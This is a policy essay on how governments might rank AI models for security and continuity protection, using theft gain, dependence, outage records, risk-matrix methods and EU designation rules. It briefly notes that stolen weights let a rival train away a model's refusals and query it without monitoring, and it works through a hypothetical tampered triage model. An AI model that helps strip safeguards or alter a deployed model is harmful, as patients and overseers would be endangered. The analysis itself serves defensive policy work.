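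Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify the thief and the model. A criminal gang usually cannot train a large model, so distillation is no use to it, but it can use stolen weights as soon as it can rent enough hardware. A rival developer can use both methods, and stolen weights would improve its distillation because it could train away the model's refusals and query it without limits or monitoring on its own servers. But stolen weights do not include the developer's later improvements, while a rival with access to the interface can start copying each new model as it appears. One count that R&D World cites puts the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026.

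How much another actor would gain from stealing a model depends most on whether it already has access. Mythos Preview was open only to approved partners, so a rival would have had to go through one of them. The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shut out everyone, including foreign developers. Outsiders cannot use an unreleased model at all.

No published study has compared a stolen copy with a distilled one from the same original, so any estimate of the difference is a guess. For a model on general sale, officials should assume that a capable rival can get part of the benefit without the weights, and count only the rest as that rival's gain from theft. They should also ask the developer to watch for mass querying, which better server security will not stop. For a restricted or unreleased model, they should count nearly all of the model's lead as the rival's gain.

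## Dependence: what would fail if a model were lost or altered

An old, cheap model can score higher on dependence than the newest one. A software company that has built its products around one model still relies on it when a better one comes out. A hospital may keep a tool for years because its staff know it, even after the model behind it is no longer worth stealing.

Counting users is the simplest way to measure dependence, but it treats someone who asks a chatbot for recipes the same as a nurse deciding which patient to see first. A rough formula brings in the rest:

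harm ≈ important activity that runs on the model each day × share that fails without it × (days to notice the fault + days to replace the model)

How much would fail if a model were lost or altered depends on how many people use it, how much their work matters, and how deeply they have built the model into that work. A nurse who treats the model's answer as a second opinion can carry on without it, but software that assigns beds automatically from the model's answers will stop. Users notice an outage within minutes, so the length of the disruption depends almost entirely on how long they take to find a replacement. If somebody has altered the model, users may take far longer to notice the change than to replace the model.

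Harm often builds up unevenly, although the formula assumes a steady rate. A payroll office can usually go a day without its software and lose almost nothing, but a power cut can kill people within hours. The Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, an essay from early 2024 on infrastructure policy, describes the ice storms that hit the Texas grid in February 2021. By its account, no resident went without power for more than three days, yet the official estimate was 246 deaths. Officials therefore need to know how long users can cope without a model as well as how long they would take to switch.

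### Adapting the indicators from finance

European supervisors already answer similar questions about the technology suppliers of banks and insurers under DORA. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets numerical tests, and a supplier must pass all of them before supervisors examine it more closely:

- It serves at least 10 percent of the firms in some category, such as banks, and those firms hold at least 10 percent of the category's assets.
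- Its customers include enough institutions whose failure would endanger others. Among banks, one of global importance is enough.
- At least 10 percent of the firms in a category have no alternative supplier "which has the required capacity", or would find it highly difficult to move to one.

In all three tests, a service counts only if it supports a critical or important function. A company that ran a booking system for staff canteens would score zero, however many banks it served. For suppliers that pass, supervisors then judge how badly losing the service would harm customers, whether those customers depend on each other, and whether the supplier relies on the same subcontractors as other suppliers.

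According to Linklaters' *Commission finalises approach to criticality criteria and oversight fees*, some commenters on the draft thought the criteria were too low and poorly matched to the size and nature of suppliers. The Commission changed little. A low threshold does limited harm in a first filter if officials are willing to drop suppliers at the second step.

### A hospital model and an office model

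Suppose 600 of a country's 5,000 hospitals use tools built on the same model for triage, which means deciding which patients need care first. If the model disappeared, these hospitals would need two weeks to switch to another, because they would have to test the new tool before trusting it with patients. A second model, which drafts letters and reports for offices, has ten times as many users, but they could switch to a rival on the same day.

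If 50 people at each hospital use the triage tool, it has 30,000 users, compared with the office model's 300,000. Losing the triage model for 14 days would mean 420,000 lost user-days, while losing the office model for at most a day would mean up to 300,000. The triage model therefore ranks higher, even without counting the greater harm of a late diagnosis than a late letter. The two losses would be equal if the office model's users needed 1.4 days to switch.

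The finance tests would exclude the office model, because its users can easily switch to another. But they might also exclude the triage model. Suppose the 600 hospitals are small rural ones that treat only 6 percent of the country's emergency patients. If a health ministry measured size by patients instead of assets, the model would meet the threshold for share of hospitals but not the one for share of patients, and the European rule requires both. A ministry should require only one, since a small rural hospital may be the only one within an hour's drive.

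The third test is better designed for this purpose. If rival suppliers could take on half of the 600 hospitals immediately, only 6 percent of the country's hospitals would lack an alternative with enough capacity. The triage model could still pass the test because moving is hard for all 12 percent. The regulation does not specify how many days a move must take to count as "highly difficult", so the ministry would have to decide whether two weeks is enough.

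The rival's capacity can also change the result for the office model. If the rival can take half the users within a day but needs four days to add servers for the rest, the loss is 150,000 + 600,000 = 750,000 user-days. This ranks the office model above the triage tool, but only if a day without one matters as much as a day without the other.

Hospitals did triage before they had the model, so they would continue to do it if the model were lost. If nurses working by hand could do four-fifths of the normal work, the loss would fall from 420,000 user-days to the equivalent of 84,000. The loss would rise again over the years as nurses who had worked without the tool retired, so the model could become more critical even if it gained no users.

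Now suppose that somebody alters the triage model instead of switching it off. The 600 hospitals see a total of 6,000 urgent patients a day, and the altered model ranks one in 200 of them too low. That is 30 patients a day, but each hospital sees only one every 20 days, and its doctors would probably put it down to ordinary error. If nobody finds the cause for 90 days, the model will have ranked 2,700 urgent patients too low. The two-week switching time hardly matters here, because hospitals would turn the tool off as soon as they knew. A body that compared results across all 600 hospitals might find the problem much sooner, and would reduce the country's dependence on the model without replacing it.

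### Outages and what users did

Documented outages have been much shorter than two weeks. Android Central's *There's a massive ChatGPT outage* reported that one in June 2025 lasted about 12 hours. On 23 July 2026, some users of OpenAI's chatbot, coding tool and developer platform had trouble for 6 hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI (2026) blamed failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider. Service was recovering when the provider's automatic defences against malicious traffic disrupted the network again. On 11 November, a fault affecting logins and several ChatGPT features lasted about 10 hours, according to a tracking service cited in International Business Times' *ChatGPT Down?*.

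Most users can wait out an outage of a few hours, so these cases are weak evidence of what would happen if a model were lost permanently. The longer suspension of Anthropic's newest models in June is not much better evidence, because customers could still use the older ones.

The number of incidents is also a poor guide. International Business Times' *ChatGPT Down For Thousands As Outage Also Hits Claude And Grok* cites a tracker that logged 192 ChatGPT incidents between October 2025 and early September 2026, and puts the average time to resolve an OpenAI outage at 456 minutes. Multiplying these figures gives about 61 days of trouble in eleven months. ChatGPT was not down for two months, so many of the incidents must have affected only some features or some users. Counts of user complaints are flawed too, because a hospital that has lost its triage tool adds no more to the total than a student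 who cannot finish an essay.

Some users do try to switch. Searches for alternatives surged during the ChatGPT outage of June 2025, according to International Business Times' *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam*. After repeated service errors, the hardware site ServeTheHome moved the upkeep of one of its dashboards from Claude to OpenAI's Codex, and found that the change caused new problems. The switch took some work even though it involved only a small team and a single dashboard.

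A substitute may also lack the capacity to serve everyone who wants it. On 10 February 2026, demand exceeded the capacity of one of OpenAI's groups of servers for about 105 minutes, because the company had moved some capacity elsewhere and not fully restored it (OpenAI's account of the incident). Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* reported that Claude failed under what Anthropic called "unprecedented demand" while ChatGPT users were trying other services. Business customers who reached Claude through its programming interface were mostly unaffected. According to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, there is so far no verified case of an outage at either Claude or ChatGPT overloading the other. The European test still rightly includes capacity, because a rival with little to spare may be able to absorb a few hundred hospitals but not a few million office workers.

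### Different models that fail together

Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026. Outages are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called it unusual for all three to go down at once. Anthropic and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, began reporting problems within minutes of each other, and OpenAI followed a little over an hour later. The outages overlapped for more than an hour, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, and Grok's was the longest at 3 hours and 37 minutes.

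Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) lists the explanations given: an outage at SpaceXAI's computing centre in Memphis, an "infrastructure issue" at Anthropic and a routing error at OpenAI. Nobody has confirmed a common cause, but Claude and Grok may well have had one, because in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre whose chips SpaceXAI owns (Epoch AI, *Colossus 1*, 2026). SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners" without naming them (Engadget, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*, 2026). OpenAI's routing error looks like a coincidence, if its account is complete.

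A customer who kept Grok as a backup for Claude would have had neither that morning. The coding tool Cursor draws on models from several providers, but this evidently did not protect it. It blamed its own failure on the problems at Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Officials should count all the products built on a model when they estimate how much activity runs on it, and leave out any alternative that runs in the same building when they estimate how easily users could switch.

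The owner of a data center can also withdraw its computing power on purpose. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceXAI, said the company reserved the right to take back its computing power from AI companies whose AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

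Products that depend on the same model can share flaws as well as outages. Developers often adapt one general-purpose model for many specialised uses, and the Mercatus Center warns that flaws in the original can pass into the adapted versions. For example, if two hospitals use triage tools that different companies built from the same model, both tools could make the same mistake, and checking one against the other would not reveal it.

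### What nobody has counted

In July 2026, 22 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, up from 18 percent eight months earlier. This figure is useful for tracking the spread of AI, but it does not distinguish a firm that drafts advertisements with a chatbot from one that would have to close without AI, or show which models firms use.

Concentration among AI providers is easier to see than its consequences. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier, so many users must share a few developers, but the count doesn't show how many hospitals, for example, rely on the same one. In Britain, the Treasury can designate suppliers to the financial system as "critical third parties", which puts those services under regulators' oversight. It began in July 2026 with Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, according to the UK government's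 *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). Five more firms followed in November (The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*). None of the nine is mainly an AI model company, although a parliamentary committee had recommended designating AI providers as well as cloud companies (FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations*, 2026). The choice may mean that British finance depends more on cloud services than on any one developer's models. It may also mean that officials can measure dependence on cloud services but can't yet measure dependence on models.

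The largest gap in the evidence is in critical infrastructure. No known public record shows which models hospitals, water companies and power grids rely on, or what each would do without them. The Mercatus Center wrote in early 2024 that water, power and pipeline systems made little use of AI, but that applications were maturing quickly. That assessment is too old to rely on now. A new survey of AI use would help only a little unless it identified the model behind each tool, and a hospital may not know which model that is because it bought the tool from a software company.

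Incident reports cannot fill the gap. The OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, lists Google's Gemini among the services that failed in September and reports that the companies confirmed the disruptions. However, International Business Times reported that Google never confirmed a full outage of Gemini. The OECD labels its summary as AI-generated.

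Finance is the sector best placed to collect better data. European financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts, which supervisors use to calculate the shares in the tests. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, released a framework in November for examining how banks use AI. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that the framework creates no new requirements. But examiners already asking a bank about its AI could also ask which model it uses and how long it would take to replace. American bank regulators have shown interest in the question of replacement. In September they announced that they would consider contract terms that make it hard to leave when deciding how to supervise the companies that run small banks' core systems (Mondaq's *Agencies Propose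 Revisions To Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*).

For hospitals and utilities, the federal agencies responsible for each sector could ask the same questions. A developer knows who pays for its model, and a software company knows which products run on it, but only the hospital knows what would happen to patients if the model stopped working, so the agencies would need to ask all three.

### Several vendors and no off switch

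The US military and intelligence agencies have a policy on dependence, but there are no published measurements of it. In NSPM-11, the White House blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". It gave the agencies until 3 October 2026 to update procurement so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several companies. Until shortly before the memorandum, Anthropic was the only AI vendor approved for classified military use, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*. The Pentagon has since signed classified deals with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

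The change arose from a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon, which wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, declared the company a supply-chain risk and turned to its rivals. In Nguyen and Horowitz, Nguyen says that bringing in several rivals is meant to keep any one of them from becoming "a choke point".

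NSPM-11 also directs agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on without the federal government's knowledge and approval. The ban on unapproved changes protects integrity as well as availability, because a developer's routine update could change how a model behaves during an operation. The approval requirement also means that a developer that discovers a dangerous fault has to get approval before withdrawing the model.

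A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers whatever its contract says, and the contract only gives the government a remedy afterwards. To remove that ability, an agency would need a copy of the weights on machines it controls, but each extra copy gives spies another place to steal them from. The clause also would not have prevented an accident like the one in Memphis.

Companies that repeatedly break these policies face losing their contracts, which would also deprive the agencies of the models. The memorandum therefore lets agency heads grant exceptions of up to a year, and they must report each one to the White House within 30 days. Some exceptions may be for testing or for sharing threat intelligence. Officials could use the rest to identify vendors that the agencies could not replace quickly, which they would need to know to assess dependence for a critical model list.

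Using several vendors gives an agency a backup only if one vendor's model can do the same work as another's. If an agency uses one company's model to plan supply convoys and another's to translate intercepted messages, it has no backup for either task.

A working backup can reduce the harm from losing a model more than extra security can. If the 600 hospitals could cut their switching time from two weeks to a day, losing the triage model would disrupt 30,000 user-days instead of 420,000, whether the cause was a hacker, a fire or a bankrupt supplier. The triage model would then rank well below the office model on user-days alone, and the government could assign its security staff elsewhere. A second model can also help detect tampering if the hospitals run it on a sample of patients and investigate when the two models disagree. This works only if the models have different origins.

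The hospitals would have to pay to test and maintain two tools, and a second company would hold patients' records. In some cases this will cost more than protecting the first tool properly.

Officials should also be sceptical of claims that users can switch. Customers can name a competing developer, but few have moved their whole operation to one for a day to see what breaks. Until the hospitals have run such a test, a ministry would be wise to record the switching time as two weeks.

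## Turning the criteria into a ranking

Once officials have scored each model for capability, marginal gain and dependence, they need a rule for combining the scores. No government is known to have published such a rule for AI models.

The choice of rule can change which model comes first. Take four hypothetical models, each scored from 0 to 5 on the three criteria:

| Hypothetical model | Capability | Marginal gain | Dependence | Sum | Product | Highest score |
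|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased frontier model | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 | 25 | 5 |
| Widely used mid-range model | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| Open-weight model | 3 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Specialised biology model | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 5 |

The unreleased model scores 1 for dependence because its developer's own researchers use it. A thief would gain nothing by stealing the open-weight model, since anyone can download it. The biology model does badly on general tests, but a weapons programme could use it to do something that no free tool allows.

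### Five ways to combine the scores

Adding the scores puts the unreleased model first by one point. A sum lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another, so the open-weight model and the biology model tie at 7 although they have almost nothing in common.

Officials can give some criteria more weight. If they double the weight of dependence, the mid-range model scores 15 and the unreleased model 12. The two models tie at a weight of 1.25, and any higher weight puts the mid-range model ahead. Above about 2.3, the open-weight model also overtakes the unreleased one. A weight of two means that one point of dependence matters as much as two points of capability, and nobody can test whether that is right. Equal weights are just as much a judgement, and in this example they give theft extra weight because capability and marginal gain overlap. If officials dropped capability,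 the mid-range model would lead by 7 to 6.

Multiplying the scores puts the mid-range model first, with 30 to the unreleased model's 25, because a single low score greatly reduces a product. Raising the unreleased model's dependence score from 1 to 2 would add one point to its sum but double its product to 50. The biology model scores 0 because nobody depends on it, however much harm a thief could do with it. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, warns that a zero can override every other rating in this way. Renumbering the scale from 1 to 6 would avoid zeros, but the two leading models would then tie at 72, although nothing about them had changed.

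Multiplying factors makes sense when harm requires all of them. For example, a burglary causes a loss only if a burglar comes, gets in and finds something to take. But a thief can profit from a model that has no users, so there is no reason to multiply the thief's gain by users' dependence on it.

A third rule lists any model that scores high enough on one criterion. With a threshold of 5, it lists every model except the open-weight one, and with a threshold of 4 it lists them all. This rule is good at catching specialised models, but it does not rank the models it lists. China's draft export controls work this way. A model can be listed for reaching 10^26 FLOP of training compute, for having more than 2 trillion parameters, or for a place in a global top ten. By ChinaTalk's figures, no released Chinese model is estimated to have reached the compute threshold, and the largest took about 2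 × 10^25 FLOP, but four Chinese models since mid-2024 have more than 2 trillion parameters. The top-ten criterion could bring in weaker models that receive a great many requests. A developer could avoid the parameter threshold by keeping its next model just under 2 trillion, but the model would also have to stay out of every top ten.

Under strict priority, officials compare models on the most important criterion and use the others only to break ties. If marginal gain comes first and capability second, the order is unreleased, biology, mid-range, open-weight. If dependence comes first, the order is mid-range, open-weight, unreleased, biology. This method needs no weights, but officials have to accept that the smallest difference on the first criterion outweighs any difference on the rest. For example, if marginal gain came first, a model with a gain of 5 and no users would rank above a model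 with a gain of 4 that every hospital relied on.

Finally, officials can give a panel of experts a list of considerations without weights, as the European directive on critical entities does for governments. The panel might reasonably decide that the unreleased and mid-range models both belong at the top, for different reasons. It could also consider factors that the scores leave out. However, a developer who disagreed would struggle to work out what evidence would change the panel's mind.

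### Why arithmetic on scores can mislead

Scores from 0 to 5 usually form an ordinal scale, which puts things in order without measuring how far apart they are. A score of 4 is not necessarily twice a score of 2, just as the runner who comes fourth in a race did not necessarily take twice as long as the one who came second. Krisper points out that people readily multiply such scores, though nobody would try to multiply the words they stand for, such as "high" and "moderate".

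Krisper illustrates the danger with two fuel leaks. One releases an ounce five times an hour, and the other releases 10 pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both arguably count as frequent, and severity depends on the size of a single release, so the small leak is a medium risk and the large one is a high risk. But the small leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

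A point may also mean different things on different scales. Suppose each extra point for marginal gain stands for ten times as much harm, while each extra point for dependence stands for another 500 hospitals. Adding the scores would treat these points as equal.

Readers make similar mistakes. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested 2,699 people online with charts based on the British government's National Risk Register, in which each category of likelihood is about five times as likely as the one below. Participants understood the charts better when the labels also rose fivefold (1, 5, 25, 125, 625) than when they ran from 1 to 5. According to a leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge research group behind the study, people got 7 of 18 comparisons right with the usual kind of chart and 11 with a redesigned one. A minister who sees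 one model scored 5 and another scored 4 may likewise assume that they matter about equally.

These charts are risk matrices, tables that combine a frequency rating and a severity rating into a level of risk. The best-known criticism of them, Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, partly because it gives the same rating to very different risks. Cox also found that matrices can be "worse than useless" when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare.

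For example, suppose that frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, that anything above 0.5 counts as high, and that frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.05 has a frequency of 0.70. The matrix rates it a medium risk because its frequency is high, but its frequency times its severity is only 0.035. A hazard with a severity of 0.35 has a frequency of 0.40, and their product is 0.14. This risk is four times as large, but the matrix ranks it below the first, as a low risk, because neither its frequency nor its severity is high.

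AI models probably show a similar pattern, since those most worth stealing tend to have few users. In the example, the two models with a 5 for marginal gain have a 1 and a 0 for dependence. When high scores on one criterion go with low scores on another, the totals are close together, so a small error can reverse the order.

Cox's critics accept much of the mathematics but question how often the problem matters. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, built a matrix from Canadian figures on infections from donated blood. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires, but the matrix still put the larger observed risks in the higher category. It reversed a ranking only when the researchers added data points they generated themselves. Risks within the "low" category did differ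 by a factor of a thousand, which confirmed the complaint about resolution. They concluded that matrices should "inform, but not drive" decisions.

Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, defends matrices because they start useful discussions and keep a workshop on track. He also objects that critics study poorly defined matrices without considering the information people put into them. This is a fair criticism of the studies, but poorly defined matrices are common in practice. JPT's *Risk management*, a review of matrices in the oil industry, found that most of the papers it examined coloured the cells inconsistently, so that some "red" risks were smaller than some "yellow" ones.

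The blood study gives only limited reassurance to anyone ranking AI models. It could check its matrix against recorded infection rates, but nobody has comparable records of what happens after frontier models are stolen. A badly wrong ranking of models might therefore look sensible for years.

One attempted fix uses only the order of the scores. Goerlandt and Reniers (2016), in *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams*, mention a proposal by Ni and colleagues based on the Borda count, a voting method. Here, a model would earn a point on each criterion for every other model it beats and half a point for every tie. In the example, the unreleased model gets 6.5 points, the mid-range model 5.5, the open-weight model 3.5 and the biology model 2.5. But the result depends on which other models are included. Suppose officials add two weak, moderately popular models that score 1 for capability,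 0 for marginal gain and 3 for dependence. The mid-range model beats both on every criterion, while the unreleased model loses to them on dependence. The mid-range model then leads by 11.5 to 10.5, even though neither leader's scores on the criteria have changed.

### Where vulnerability belongs

Analysts of terrorism usually rank targets with a different formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

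The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 articles and reports, finds that the literature generally defines terrorism risk by threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat is the chance that somebody attacks, vulnerability is the chance that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. Multiplying the three is reasonable because an attack does harm only if it takes place and succeeds.

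Capability, marginal gain and dependence help estimate consequence. Marginal gain also helps estimate threat, since a spy service will presumably try hardest to steal the models that would help it most. A separate score for threat would therefore partly double-count marginal gain. None of the three criteria measures vulnerability, so officials have to decide whether to add it.

The argument for adding vulnerability to the criteria is that protection is meant to prevent losses. Suppose that theft of the unreleased model and theft of the biology model would do equal harm. The first belongs to a large company, where a thief has a 10 percent chance of success in a given year, and the second to a university laboratory, where the chance is 40 percent. The expected loss from the biology model is then four times as high. If the ranking left out vulnerability, the government might assign the best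 security staff to the company, even though the laboratory needed them more.

If vulnerability counts towards importance, a model becomes less important whenever its owner improves security. A laboratory might accept government help, fix its weaknesses, drop off the list, lose the help and become vulnerable again. Vulnerability is also hard to assess. Officials can estimate the effects of a theft before a model is finished, but they have to inspect the site to learn how well its owner guards it, and the answer may change whenever somebody finds a new software flaw. And if such a list leaked, thieves could see which valuable models were easiest to steal.

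It is therefore better to rank models by consequence alone and to consider vulnerability afterwards, when deciding whom to help first. That decision should depend on how far help would reduce the vulnerability. If government staff could cut the laboratory's risk from 40 percent to 10 percent but the company's only from 10 percent to 8 percent, the laboratory should come first. If the laboratory had nobody to carry out their advice and its risk fell only to 38 percent, the two would be level.

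Even this improved order can mislead, because thieves respond to what defenders do. A second paper by Cox, *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008), criticises the formula for ignoring both this response and the links between its terms. If thieves are more likely to try when security is weak, for example, multiplying the average threat by the average vulnerability understates the risk. Cox recommends predicting the attacker's best response to each possible defence and choosing a defence on that basis.

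Suppose that two developers hold equally valuable models. A thief would have a 60 percent chance of stealing one and a 40 percent chance of stealing the other, and the government has the resources to cut these chances by a total of 30 percentage points. If it spends everything on the weaker developer, that developer's risk falls to 30 percent, but the thief can target the other and succeed 40 percent of the time. If it instead lowers both risks to 35 percent, the thief's best chance is only 35 percent. A government that worked down a ranking, protecting the weaker developer as much as it could before moving to the next, would miss this solution.

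### One list for theft and another for continuity

The trouble with every combined score in the example comes from mixing different kinds of harm. A government's total expected harm from one model is roughly

chance of theft × harm from theft
+ chance of loss × harm from loss
+ chance of alteration × harm from alteration

Marginal gain affects only the first line, and dependence mainly affects the other two. Officials could therefore keep one list for theft, based on capability and marginal gain, and another for continuity, based on dependence and the harm an altered model could cause.

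| Hypothetical model | Theft: capability + marginal gain | Continuity: dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased frontier model | 10 | 1 |
| Specialised biology model | 7 | 0 |
| Widely used mid-range model | 5 | 5 |
| Open-weight model | 3 | 4 |

Multiplying the two scores on the theft list gives 25, 10, 6 and 0, and ranks the models in the same order as adding them. The choice of method matters less here because both criteria concern the same harm. The open-weight model should come off this list, however capable it is.

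The biology model still ranks second because of a questionable score. It ties with the unreleased model on marginal gain and ranks lower only because of a general test that has little to do with biology. When officials have a good estimate of marginal gain, they should rank by it. Capability is more useful for a new model that nobody has yet compared with the free alternatives.

For the continuity list, officials would have to count what would stop if a model disappeared and, as the hospital triage example showed, separately estimate the harm if it were altered. They would also need to consider future users, because someone who tampers with the unreleased model now could harm everyone who uses it after its release. That model's score of 1 is therefore too low for integrity if its developer expects millions of customers. The open-weight model belongs high on the continuity list, although it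 doesn't belong on the other list.

Separate lists would depart from common practice. According to *Critical risk identification in construction projects using 2D and 3D risk matrices*, most uses of risk matrices treat impact as one total. A total is adequate when the same measure deals with every kind of harm, as a sprinkler system protects both a building and the people in it. For AI models, different harms need different measures. Vetting engineers, for example, does little for a hospital whose supplier goes bankrupt. With two lists, the biology laboratory would be near the top of the list for security advice and would not be on the list for backup plans.

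### The case for a single list

A government has to divide one budget between preventing theft and keeping services running. Having separate lists for the two goals only postpones that decision. If a different agency keeps each list, the agencies may also work against each other. One might want more copies of a model's weights so that the service can survive a fire, while the other wants fewer copies to reduce the risk of theft. A single authority can settle such a dispute and draw up one plan for a leading released model that scores high on every criterion.

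Governments may not see protecting intellectual property and protecting state security as separate aims. China's draft puts controls that mainly serve one in the same catalogue as controls that mainly serve the other, and ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping treated protecting intellectual property as part of protecting state security.

These are good reasons to have a single authority and budget, but the authority can still work from two lists. To divide the money, it has to compare what additional money would achieve on each list, in a common unit such as dollars or lives. Suppose $10 million would cut the yearly chance that someone steals the unreleased model from 10 percent to 8 percent, and the theft would cost the country $5 billion. The expected saving is $100 million a year. The same money might pay for a backup that shortens a loss of the mid-range model from 14 days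 to one. If such a loss has a 5 percent chance each year and costs $200 million a day, the expected saving is $130 million a year.

The backup ranks narrowly first, but only because of the assumed cost of the theft. Guarding the model weights would save $20 million if the theft cost $1 billion, and $1 billion if it cost $50 billion. Nobody can currently estimate the cost much more precisely than that. A combined score includes the same guess in its weighting, where a minister is less likely to notice it.

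### Error in the scores, and a few broad tiers

Scores for AI models will often be wrong by a point. In *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) found that assessors gave vastly different ratings to the same hazard in public leisure and travel, even after long reflection. They traced the differences to people's worldviews and beliefs. A panel scoring AI models may split in the same way, for example between members who think war with China is likely and members who do not, and discussing the models further would not bring them together.

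Small scoring errors can change an exact ranking. Suppose that each score in the example is equally likely to be one point too high, correct or one point too low, ignoring the limits of the scale. The unreleased model leads the mid-range model by 11 to 10, but there is only about a 60 percent chance that it is really ahead, with a 17 percent chance of a tie and a 23 percent chance that the mid-range model should rank above it. The unreleased model's 11-to-7 lead over the open-weight model has a 96 percent chance of being real. With errors of this size, officials could defend sorting the models into two groups, but not ranking them from first to fourth.

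Officials can reduce some of the error by asking experts better questions. For a similar problem in weather forecasting, *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) proposes that forecasters give a probability for each of several exactly defined thresholds, such as more than 100, 150 or 200 millimetres of rain in a day. The categories overlap, so "moderate or worse" includes "severe". If they were separate and a warning required a 10 percent chance in any one category, a forecast of 9 percent each for moderate, severe and extreme rain would produce no warning, while an 11 percent chance of only moderate rain would produce one.

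Officials could use the same form to ask how likely it is that a thief who stole an AI model would gain a lead of at least three months, six months or a year over anyone using free models. Two experts who gave the same probabilities would then put the model in the same tier. Taggart and Wilke also provide a way to score forecasters against what happens. Thefts are too rare to score them on, but officials would find out within a year whether an open-weight model had caught up, and they could give more weight to the experts who had predicted this best. For dependence, they could compare predicted switching times with those in practice drills.

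Each score should also come with a note on the strength of the evidence, so that officials can see whether a model is in a low tier because it matters little or because nobody has studied it. Goerlandt and Reniers describe a scheme that rates uncertainty as low only if the assumptions are reasonable, plenty of reliable data exist, experts agree and the underlying process is well understood. A serious problem with any one of these makes the uncertainty high. Most scores for dependence would currently be highly uncertain because data are lacking.

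Evidence of this quality supports a few broad tiers better than an exact order. A government could attach a security level to each tier, and it needs no more tiers than it has different packages of protection. If officials have only two packages to offer, arguing over whether a model is seventh or eighth wastes their time. Taggart and Wilke's rule that the level never falls when severity or certainty rises would also prevent the inconsistent colouring found in the oil industry.

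Near the border between two tiers, one point can make a large difference to how much protection a model gets. Officials could recheck every model within a point of a border and ask which score is most likely to be wrong. Tiers also hide differences within a group, as the thousandfold range in the blood study shows. When one inspection team has to choose between two models in the top tier, officials should compare them directly, including how well their owners already guard them and how much the visit would help.

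## Who designates models, and how much is made public

Someone needs the authority to put a model in a category, and its developer may want to dispute the decision. The European Union and the United States both have a procedure for this, although neither created its category as a list of models to protect. The European Commission applies public criteria set out in law, while the Director of the NSA applies a classified test. Developers take part in the US process only if they choose to.

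### How a model gets systemic-risk status in Europe

In the EU, the developer normally starts the designation procedure. *Article 52* of the AI Act currently gives a developer at most two weeks to notify the European Commission of a model with high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The two weeks start when the model meets this condition or when it becomes known that it will, so the deadline can fall before training begins. A developer that decides on 1 March to train a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, starting in April, must notify the Commission by 15 March. One that expected to stay just below the threshold but crosses it on 10 June has until 24 June. If a developer never notifies the Commission, the Commission can designate the model once it learns of it.

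When it notifies the Commission, the developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It is up to the developer to substantiate this. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer could argue, for example, that its model falls short of the most advanced ones despite the compute used to train it. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties, which include securing the model against theft, end when it tells the developer. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a developer can't delay them by submitting a weak argument. A developer with a strong argument could still wait a long time for relief, since Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

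The Commission can also designate a model that never reached the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel. It then has to consider seven criteria in an annex to the Act, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or an indication of it such as cost, time or energy use;
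- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use;
- the model's reach in the European market, which the Commission presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end users.

The annex gives these criteria no weights, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an "overall assessment" of them. But the Commission writes in its answers to common questions about the Act that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be "decisive". It could therefore designate a model that is too small to meet the compute threshold but becomes dangerous when someone gives it the right software.

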